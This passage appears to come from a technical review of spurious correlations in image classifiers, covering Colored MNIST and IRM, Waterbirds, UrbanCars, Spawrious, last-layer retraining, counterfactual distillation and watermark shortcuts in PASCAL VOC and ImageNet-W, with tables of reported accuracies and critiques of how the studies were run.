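Averaging accuracy over the three test environments hides this failure. DomainBed tests on each environment in turn and trains on the other two, and ERM averages 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. ERM scores 72.7% and 73.2% in the two cases where the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so it is almost or completely useless and ordinary training learns the digit. Only the third case, with the reversed environment held out for testing,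 shows whether a method can ignore a feature that helps in training. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) rightly treats the three cases separately when evaluating a new method on this benchmark, with settings chosen on the training environments.

### Versions of the dataset that favour IRM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average across their datasets when all used the same selection procedure. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, replied that whether IRM improves on ERM should depend on how the spurious correlation arises. They compared the two methods on the original Colored MNIST and three new versions, each with two training environments and a third for testing. The errors below are for 60,000 training images.

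| Version | Source of the correlation | ERM error | IRM error | Digit-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | No label noise; images with a matching colour are more likely to enter the training set | 8.15% | 9.62% | 0% |
| Original | Colour depends on the noisy label | 71.96% | 32.78% | 25% |
| Confounded | Colour depends on whether the noise flipped the label | 67.62% | 44.92% | 25% |
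| Hybrid | Colour follows the original scheme in 80% of images and the confounded one in the rest | 59.70% | 32.80% | 25% |

In the first version, the colour matches the label as often as in the original, with the same reversal at test, but the digit always gives the right label. Ordinary training learned to use the digit when given enough data, and its error fell from 47.27% with 1,000 images to 8.15% with 60,000. Its severe failure on the original dataset therefore depends on the 25% label noise, which makes the digit less reliable than the colour. Without the noise, the colour is the less reliable feature, and a network relies on it too much mainly because it was trained on too few images.

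In the confounded version, colour alone is a weak guide to the label, but in training it indicates with 85% reliability whether the label has been flipped to contradict the digit. The best rule on the training data predicts the label from the digit and reverses that prediction when the colour indicates a flip, which is an exclusive-or of the two features. This rule is also right 85% of the time in training, but only 10% at test. IRM reduced the error to about 45%, which Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge is only marginally better than guessing.

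Even where IRM helps, it needs a lot of data. On the original version, its error was 77.12% with 1,000 images, close to ERM's 78.04%, and fell to 60.42% with 10,000. This is consistent with the penalty depending on a weak signal, a difference of ten percentage points in how often colour correctly predicts the label.

Ahuja and colleagues use these findings to explain the DomainBed results. People labelled most of DomainBed's photographs, and they would presumably give an image the same label whichever environment it came from. In that case, as in the covariate-shift version, theory predicts no clear winner. The explanation is plausible for the photographs, but it cannot account for the 10.1% that IRM scored on reversed colours, where the probability of the label given the image changes between environments.

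The selection procedure probably accounts for that difference. Ahuja and colleagues also chose *λ* by accuracy on held-back training images, yet IRM reached an error of 32.78%. They tried only four values, from 10,000 to 100,000, all far above the level at which the digit-only rule overtakes the colour-only one, so validation could not select a weak penalty. They also took the network design and the step at which the penalty becomes strong from the original experiment, whose settings were influenced by test accuracy, so some knowledge of the shift had entered the experiment before they selected *λ*.

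### Image noise and other planted features

A small change to the training images can also remove IRM's advantage. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the pixels in one of the two training environments. They trained each method 100 times and tested it on clean images with reversed colours.

| Method | Both environments clean | Moderate noise in one | Strong noise in one |
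|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.08% | 35.38% | 35.64% |
| IRMv1 | 67.46% | 36.92% | 31.19% |
| VREx | 69.02% | 43.18% | 32.98% |
| ICorr | 68.33% | 53.73% | 44.16% |

VREx penalises differences in loss between environments. If one environment is noisier, even a classifier that uses only the digit has a higher loss there, because the digits are harder to read. VREx then penalises the right solution, and noise affects the derivative in IRMv1 in a similar way. Jin and colleagues propose ICorr, which instead penalises differences in the covariance between output and label. Independent noise does not change this covariance for the ideal linear predictor. ICorr helped, but its results with moderate noise ranged from 26.69% to 69.40% across runs, so a user who trained a single network could not count on getting the average. All the methods kept the settings of earlier Colored MNIST experiments, and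 Jin and colleagues counted a test accuracy only if it was below the training accuracy. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how each would do on an unknown shift.

Researchers still use Colored MNIST widely. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls it a standard task and, following DomainBed, chooses settings using the training environments. Others have changed the planted feature. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) rotates the digits as well as colouring them, so that environments differ in two respects. This version can expose the opposite fault from relying on colour, which is discarding part of the digit's shape along with the colour by forcing the representation to be the same in every environment.

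*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) replaces colour with a bright marker in the image and compares thirteen methods for finding invariant predictors. There are four training environments, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the relation between marker and label reverses at test. Four combinations of method and penalty strength performed nearly as well as a digit-only classifier. In every run, these networks scored a random image of a digit from 0 to 4 (label 1) above a random image of a digit from 5 to 9 more than 96.7% of the time. Several methods can therefore find invariant predictors, including when the planted feature is not colour. But the penalty strength at which the networks switched from using the marker to using the digit differed between methods, so choosing the strength remains a problem.

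All these tests count any use of the planted feature as a fault. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) adds a version in which colour directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments. A classifier that discards colour in this version loses useful information, much as a skin-lesion classifier might if it ignored a doctor's ink marks. IRM would still discard colour, because its relation to the label is not constant. A high score on the original Colored MNIST is evidence that a method can find a constant relation when the environments reveal it. The score does not show that a classifier ought to use the features with a constant relation, because the experimenter assumed this when deciding that the digit defines the class.

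## Photographic benchmarks, remedies and retraining

Red and green digits look little like photographs, so several research teams have repeated the planted-feature experiment with photographs of birds, cars and dogs. In these versions, the planted feature is a background, a second object or both. Researchers usually report results separately for each group, meaning each combination of class and planted feature. The most common score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

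### Waterbirds

Each image in Waterbirds shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a landscape from another, and the network has to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In training, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports the group sizes, which are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The paper assigns these sizes to the groups in reverse order, but landbirds are the larger class.) The test set has 5,794 images, with half of each class on each background, so it is a randomised test. Any one mismatched group, such as waterbirds on land, is a swapped test.

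Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. It correctly classified 99.6% of landbirds on land and 96.5% of waterbirds on water, but only 86.5% of landbirds on water and 72.9% of waterbirds on land.

To see how much of this comes from the correlation, Kirichenko and colleagues varied its strength and tested the networks on birds against plain grey backgrounds, which removes the spurious feature. Their networks, too, were pretrained on ImageNet.

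| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, bird on landscape | Worst-group accuracy, bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on landscapes was hardly better than that of the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently lower worst-group accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does, though the network may also have brought associations with it from ImageNet. It is therefore fairer to measure the effect of the correlation against the first row, where the landscapes are familiar but uninformative. Compared with that row, worst-group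 accuracy is 18 points lower with the 95% correlation and 53.5 points lower with the perfect one.

### A background and an object together

Real photographs rarely contain just one spurious feature, so in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues planted two in a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image has a car in the middle, and the network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The planted features are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object to the right of the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also built a watermark test for ImageNet.

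Each of the two cues matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, neither cue is correlated with the car.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate when Li and colleagues weighted the test groups as in training. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, 11.2 points when only the object was wrong and 69.2 points when both were wrong. With both wrong, accuracy was 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

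The combined loss is far more than the sum of the two separate losses, as one would expect if the network adds up evidence. Suppose the car contributes 5 to the margin of the right answer, and each cue adds 3 if it matches and subtracts 3 if it does not. The margin is 11 when both cues match, 5 when one is wrong and −1 when both are. An experimenter who changed only the background would see no errors. Tests that alter a single feature can therefore understate how much a network relies on it, because another spurious feature may keep the margin positive.

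Li and colleagues then applied remedies to one cue at a time. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over *w*: max over groups *g* of *R*_g(*w*),

where *R*_g is the average loss in group *g* and *w* stands for the network's weights. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Because the planted feature itself defines the groups, giving them equal weight makes it useless for predicting the class. A cruder remedy, subsampling, discards images until all groups are the same size. The table gives the points of accuracy lost in each kind of test group, with a plus sign for a gain.

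| Training | Cue labels used | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 60.2 | +2.5 | 62.4 |

When labels were available for only one cue, both remedies reduced reliance on that cue and increased reliance on the other. Gradient starvation would explain this. A network that can classify confidently from the background learns the object more slowly. Equal group weights remove the benefit of using the background, so the background no longer slows learning of the object, which still matches the car 95% of the time.

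Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, treats the images it misclassifies as the exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. On UrbanCars, the result depended on which cue the first network was using when its training stopped. After one epoch, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT based on the first epoch's mistakes lowered the background loss to 8.1 points and raised the object loss to 13.3, while JTT based on the second epoch's mistakes gave a background loss of 23.3 points and an object loss of 5.3.

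The trade-off is common, but some methods avoid it. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that came from the work on gradient starvation, lowered all three losses, to 15.0, 3.6 and 36.1 points. Last Layer Ensemble, the method Li and colleagues propose, did best, lowering them to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It trains separate final layers on images altered in different ways (here, with backgrounds or objects swapped between classes) and a further classifier that weights each layer's output. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to know in advance which cues are spurious and how to alter them.

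### Generated dogs and a shared test package

Cut-out objects can look pasted on. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using whole pictures generated with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. The researchers used a captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog. The dataset has 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as beach, jungle and snow, with the same number of images for every breed.

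Spawrious has two designs, each with three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one design, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all breeds share one other background. At test time, every breed appears on a background it never had in training, usually one that was paired with another breed.

In the many-to-many design, two breeds appear in training only against one pair of backgrounds, and the other two breeds only against another pair. The test set swaps the background pairs. A network that used the background to narrow the answer to two breeds, and the dog's appearance to choose between them, would make no errors in training and get every test image wrong.

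| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

On new images with the training backgrounds, accuracy was 98–99%. The many-to-many results are lower in two of three cases but still far above zero, even though the background always indicated the correct pair in training. It probably helped that the network had to use the dogs' appearance to separate breeds within a pair, and that it had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds.

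Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training performed and offered no theory of why some combinations are harder. The ranking of remedies changed with the size of the network. MMD-AAE, which pushes the network's features towards the same distribution in every environment, had the best average with a ResNet-18 (71.9%, against 63.1% for ordinary training). With a ResNet-50, it matched ordinary training at about 70%, while CORAL, a related method that matches only the averages and covariances of the features, reached 77.5%. IRM beat ordinary training by less than two points with the ResNet-50 and fell more than two points below it with the ResNet-18.

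Comparisons like these are hard across papers because research groups tune and train differently. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCo, a software package that runs many remedies under the same conditions and includes two datasets. SpuCoMNIST is synthetic and lets experimenters control how hard the spurious feature is to learn and how many labels are wrong. SpuCoAnimals has four classes from ImageNet and two spurious correlations. On SpuCoMNIST, methods that infer the groups performed poorly when the spurious features were subtler, and even a small share of wrong labels hurt group-robust training.

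SpuCo's most useful result is that success on Waterbirds depends heavily on features learned in pretraining. Ordinary training from ImageNet weights gave a worst-group accuracy between 65.7% and 80.1%, depending on data augmentation and early stopping, while training from random weights gave between 10.3% and 23.5%. Remedies did not make up for the lack of pretraining. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy only to about 51%, which is roughly chance. A few thousand images, with only about 1,100 waterbirds among them, are apparently too few for a network to learn what distinguishes the birds, regardless of background.

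### Does the network still represent the object?

The grey-background results also show that the network trained with a perfect correlation could still recognise the birds. It scored only 38.4% on its worst group of landscapes, but 94.0% when the landscape was removed. The background had outweighed the bird, much as a texture weighted 5 outweighs a digit weighted 3. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar additive effect on Waterbirds, where the logits for a full image are approximately the logits for the bird plus the logits for the background.

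Pretraining could account for this too, so they ran a similar test on small networks that started from random weights. They used Dominoes, which are stacked pairs of images like those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The top half of each image contained the planted feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The core feature in the bottom half was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The top half matched the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

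When the two halves matched in every training image, the networks classified images by the top digit and had 0% accuracy on their worst group. Blacking out the top half is an imperfect test of what the networks had learned about the bottom half, because a black square has few white pixels and may look more like a 1 than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a decoder on the activations of the final convolutional layer, using images in which the two halves were unrelated.

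At 95% and 99%, decoding was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it was still accurate for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks, where the halves differed most in difficulty. So Shah and colleagues were right that the networks' answers did not depend on the vehicle, but networks often still represent a feature when their answers don't depend on it.

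Decoding a feature from a network is, on its own, weak evidence that the network learned it during training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode shape and colour from networks with random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded from an additional baseline that their networks had learned more than a trivial representation of the bottom half of the image. They accept that planted features can suppress others, as Hermann and Lampinen observed, but consider this less typical of practical tasks.

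### Retraining the last layer

If the object is still represented, changing how the network weighs its features may be enough to fix its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, and it works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others. For each image *x* they now produce a fixed list of features, *z*₁(*x*), …, *z*_d(*x*).
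3. From images set aside earlier, draw the same number from every group, so that the planted feature no longer predicts the class.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these images, with the score *s* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ(*x*) and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat with other random draws, average the weights and use the result as the new last layer.

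The last step takes little computation because it is an ordinary logistic regression. Le and colleagues found that the method raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water, but lowered it by four points for landbirds on land. In the SpuCo comparison, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, fairly close to the published 92.9%.

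Joshi and colleagues, however, got only 50.8% with last-layer retraining when they started from random weights. They point out that with a pretrained network, it is unclear whether the network learned anything from a remedy or whether the remedy only reweighted what the network had learned from ImageNet. The Dominoes results show that pretraining is not always necessary. But group balancing, which trains all the layers, also failed on Waterbirds from random weights, so the likely obstacle there is that no layer had good bird features.

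It is also unclear why last-layer retraining works so well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025) discusses evidence that balanced groups are not essential, since retraining can help the worst group even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. The paper tested whether retraining helps by reducing neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to map all images of a class to nearly the same features, but the experiments did not support that explanation. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) also avoids using group labels during retraining, by giving more weight to images that the first network predicts poorly.

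### What retraining leaves in place

Retraining the last layer changes only the weights on the features, so a feature that mixes the object with the planted cue stays mixed. Le and colleagues looked for such features in a network that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appeared in nearly half of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones. After retraining, 96% of the last layer's weights were zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds.

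Retraining switched off neurons that had responded mainly to patches or image borders. It kept neurons that responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch, but it also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from heat maps of individual neurons, which Le and colleagues concede may be inaccurate.

Another problem with their accuracy figures is that the researchers pasted patches onto some of the malignant images used for retraining and testing, because no malignant lesion came with a patch.

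| Lesion | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before retraining, pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions did not change the network's accuracy on them, although it should have lowered accuracy if the network took patches as a sign of a benign lesion. After retraining, the pasted patch raised accuracy by almost 13 points. One explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones and the retrained layer learned to treat them as a sign of malignancy. A nominally balanced dataset can contain a new planted feature if the experimenter had to manufacture one of its groups.

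Invariance of a network's output is a different matter from invariance of its features. Let *z*(*x*) be the features that enter the last layer and **w** the weights that turn them into a score. A change Δ*x* in the image leaves the score unchanged whenever

**w** · (*z*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *z*(*x*)) = 0.

When the object changes, the features can change a great deal without affecting the output, provided the change is perpendicular to **w**. This is why retraining one layer can restore accuracy. The repaired network's output may no longer depend on the background, but its features may still encode it, so further training on biased data could bring the reliance back. Park and colleagues' experiment with fixed representations makes this plausible, since a new classifier on good pretrained features followed the planted texture whenever the texture predicted the class perfectly.

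### Remedies with very few exceptions

Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five remedies on datasets with far fewer mismatched images. Their main datasets each had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the planted or naturally occurring cue matched the class 98% of the time, so each of the two rare groups had eight training images and two validation images. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights.

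Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested two methods that search for the cue inside the network. Let **a** be the activations of some layer, and let *q* be 1 if the image contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Within one class, the direction

**v** = cov(**a**, *q*) / var(*q*)

shows how the cue shifts the activations. P-ClArC removes this direction by replacing **a** with **a** − **v**(**v** · (**a** − **m**)), where **v** has length 1 and **m** is the average activation of images without the cue. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and penalises the network if its output changes along **v**. The first method thus aims at an invariant representation and the second at an invariant output. Both can damage recognition of the object if its features are not perpendicular to **v**.

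*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates the missing images. An image generator alters each training image slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed class. If the network classifies a dark square on a dark background as "bright" only because the background got lighter, the teacher rejects the change, and the new image joins the training set with its old label, "dark". The network then trains on the enlarged set. Nobody has to identify the cue beforehand, because the generator alters whatever the network relies on.

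The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Dataset | Cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | watermark opacity | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
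| Blond hair | gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue | hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four of these five datasets. However, it left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% on a second version of the tumour data in which only one group was rare, while last-layer retraining reached 81.8%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed to improve accuracy there.

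The poor results for last-layer retraining are weak evidence against the method as its inventors describe it. To give every remedy the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on 32 images from the original training set, eight per group. In most cases the network had memorised the exceptions and already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. They also continued from the old last layer instead of fitting a new one. On the follicle data, a real medical collection with 93 retraining images per group, the network initially classified 81.6% of the retraining images correctly, and the method came second. Fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore leave a network's reliance on a spurious feature unchanged if the network was already trained on the same images. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from the already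 trained network.

In this comparison, CFKD had help that the other methods lacked, from an "oracle" teacher, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. The oracle stands in for a human expert, but the direct evidence for human teachers is thinner. Bender and colleagues report that a human teacher improved a network on the Squares data, with a weaker correlation than in the table. A teacher who answered at random ruined the network, so the gain came from the human's judgements and not just from having more images.

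The choice of generator also affects the result. Accuracy on Squares rose from 51.1% to 94.5% with SCE, the generator Bender and colleagues favour, but did not rise with ACE, an older one.

The 2026 study is also less independent than its title suggests, because Bender helped to invent CFKD and most of the figures for the symmetric datasets are identical to those in the 2025 paper. The main changes concern last-layer retraining, whose accuracy on the follicles rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, cutting CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2.

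### The information each remedy needs

Group labels are hard to get unless an experimenter planted the feature. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them automatically with SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the pixels behind each prediction and sorts the maps into clusters. It worked well for background brightness. For the watermark on faces, it marked 30 non-smiling images as exceptions, but only 20% of them were. For gender, it gave nothing usable, partly because it grouped the portraits by background colour. Clustering algorithms rarely found the groups without help, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand.

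With labels from SpRAy instead of correct ones, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the smiling faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Group DRO's rose from 56.3% to 59.6%, although worse labels should not help. This probably happened because the researchers chose settings by accuracy on validation images. With two images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky guess can determine which network is chosen. Methods with many settings to tune suffer most. Even on the larger follicle set, the P-ClArC network chosen by validation accuracy scored 76.6% on the test, while one that differed only in how it computed **v** would have scored 81.1%. CFKD instead selects networks by the share of altered images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, which doesn't require examples from the rare groups.

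Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose when to stop training. On UrbanCars, for example, Li and colleagues chose the stopping point for every method by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

The hardest case is a planted feature that matches the class in every training image, as in shiftMNIST. The mismatched groups are then empty.

| Remedy | What it needs | If the planted feature always matches in training |
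|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training images | Cannot be applied, as some groups are empty |
| JTT | Mistakes by a first network; labelled validation images for tuning | No exceptions for the first network to get wrong |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels | Works only if the balanced set comes from elsewhere and the features encode the object |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Cue labels, and one class that appears both with and without the cue | Cannot compute **v** if each class has only one value of the cue |
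| Last Layer Ensemble | Knowledge of the cue and a way to alter it | Can still create the missing combinations |
| CFKD | An image generator and a teacher | Still improved the networks tested |

Bender and colleagues tested this case on Squares and smiling faces, and CFKD remained effective. They left out last-layer retraining because they considered it inapplicable, which is correct if only the biased images are available. The Dominoes experiments show that a new last layer trained on a separate balanced set can recover digits and clothes, though not cars and trucks, even after the network was trained with a perfect correlation.

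Every remedy that works uses information about the object from outside the biased training set, either from a balanced sample, from a person who knows which cue is spurious, or from a teacher's labels.

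## Watermarks and textures in networks trained on ordinary photographs

Nobody has planted the spurious features in ordinary photographs or listed which ones predict each class. Researchers can still add, swap or suppress a suspected feature in the test images and check whether a trained network's prediction changes. This test permits the same causal conclusion about the network's output as a test with a planted feature. But the researchers did not control the training data, so they rarely know how often the feature matched the class there, and they can test only features they already suspect.

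### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that was a standard benchmark for several years. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small local patterns in each of eight overlapping areas of the image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of the class above other pictures, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for Fisher vectors.

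Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each classifier used. This method passes the score for a class backwards through the classifier and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score. The largest shares were on the horse and rider for the network, but in the bottom left corner for Fisher vectors, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the PASCAL challenge nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

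The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had virtually no effect on the neural network in the same study. The best-known example of a watermark shortcut therefore comes from a classifier that is not a neural network.

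Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Fisher vectors keep separate numbers for each area of the image, so a linear classifier can rely heavily on one corner. The network had also learned to recognize animals from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. The second reason fits the Waterbirds results, where networks without pretraining did far worse. But comparing the Fisher vector classifier with the network cannot show how much each reason contributed, because the two classifiers differed in both respects.

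The network, by contrast, used padding to recognise aeroplanes. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had extended the photographs by repeating their border pixels, which gave most aeroplane pictures a plain blue margin. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output. The researchers had planted this feature by accident and did not notice it when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only with SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender later used to look for exceptions. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. A person still had to decide which clusters were legitimate.

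### How a watermark came to indicate "carton"

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the validation pictures of cartons have them, so ordinary validation happened to test how well networks classify cartons without the characters. ResNet-50 classified 48% of the cartons correctly, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes, although cartons may also be harder to classify than most objects.

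Li and colleagues, who also built the UrbanCars dataset, found that heat maps for the training pictures highlighted the characters. But the carton was in the same place as the characters, so the maps could not show which of the two the network relied on. They suggest this is one reason nobody had found the shortcut earlier.

They therefore made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a watermark on every picture. It consists of the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times in half-transparent white. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the font size is 36, so the six characters run across almost the whole width, a little above the middle. Li and colleagues use two measures:

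- The *IN-W Gap* is the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes when the watermark is added.
- The *Carton Gap* is the change in accuracy on cartons alone.

Adding the watermark to carton images recreates the pairing from training, as in an aligned test, so a network that relies on the watermark should classify them more accurately. In images of any other class, the watermark is a cue for the wrong class, as in a swapped test.

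Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models in the main comparison. It fell most for an ordinary ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points on average. The table gives some of the results.

| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Fall with watermark | Rise on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix (pastes pieces of other images in) | 78.5% | 14.8 | 22 |
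| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 (pretrained without labels) | 74.6% | 20.7 | 44 |
| ResNet-50, images with altered textures | 60.1% | 17.3 | 52 |
| ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, ordinary | 79.6% | 6.2 | 34 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE (pretrained to fill in missing patches) | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 |

The fall in overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the watermark, because writing across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object. CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 0.01 of a percentage point, so hardly any of its new errors can have been "carton" predictions. Watermarks in other scripts help show roughly how much accuracy is lost because the object is partly hidden. With Arabic writing, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points of accuracy overall but gained only 4 on cartons.

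The Carton Gap is the more trustworthy measure because a watermark that hides part of a carton should lower accuracy, not raise it. By this measure, large transformers look much less safe. The ordinary ViT-L/16 lost only 6.2 points overall, but its gain on cartons was almost as large as ResNet-50's. The obstruction reduced its accuracy less, but the link between watermark and carton remained. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes the accuracy for cartons by 2 points, and small differences between models mean little.

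In tests by Li and colleagues, Korean characters raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 34 points, Chinese numerals by 22 and Japanese characters by 18, while Latin and Arabic letters raised it by only 4 to 8. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of the watermark matters more than its content, but these results suggest that the writing had to look something like the writing on the training pictures, even if the words were different.

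Training on ImageNet appears to strengthen the link between watermarks and cartons. SWAG models are first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and then either the last layer or all the weights are trained on ImageNet. For each of the four architectures tested, models with all their weights trained on ImageNet gained more on cartons (18 to 30 points, compared with 6 to 22). CLIP models that had never trained on ImageNet still gained 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked pictures of cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models, so the correlation probably comes from the web itself.

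Once the feature is known, it is fairly easy to weaken. Retraining only ResNet-50's last layer, with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters added to the training pictures, reduced the overall loss from 25.4 to 5.8 points and the gain on cartons from 30 to 14. Augmentations aimed at texture or background increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points. This increase amounts to three pictures, though Li and colleagues cite it as further evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. Their explanation is plausible, since repainting a picture's surfaces leaves the outlines of the characters visible, but UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence for the general effect.

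### Does a network prefer texture to shape?

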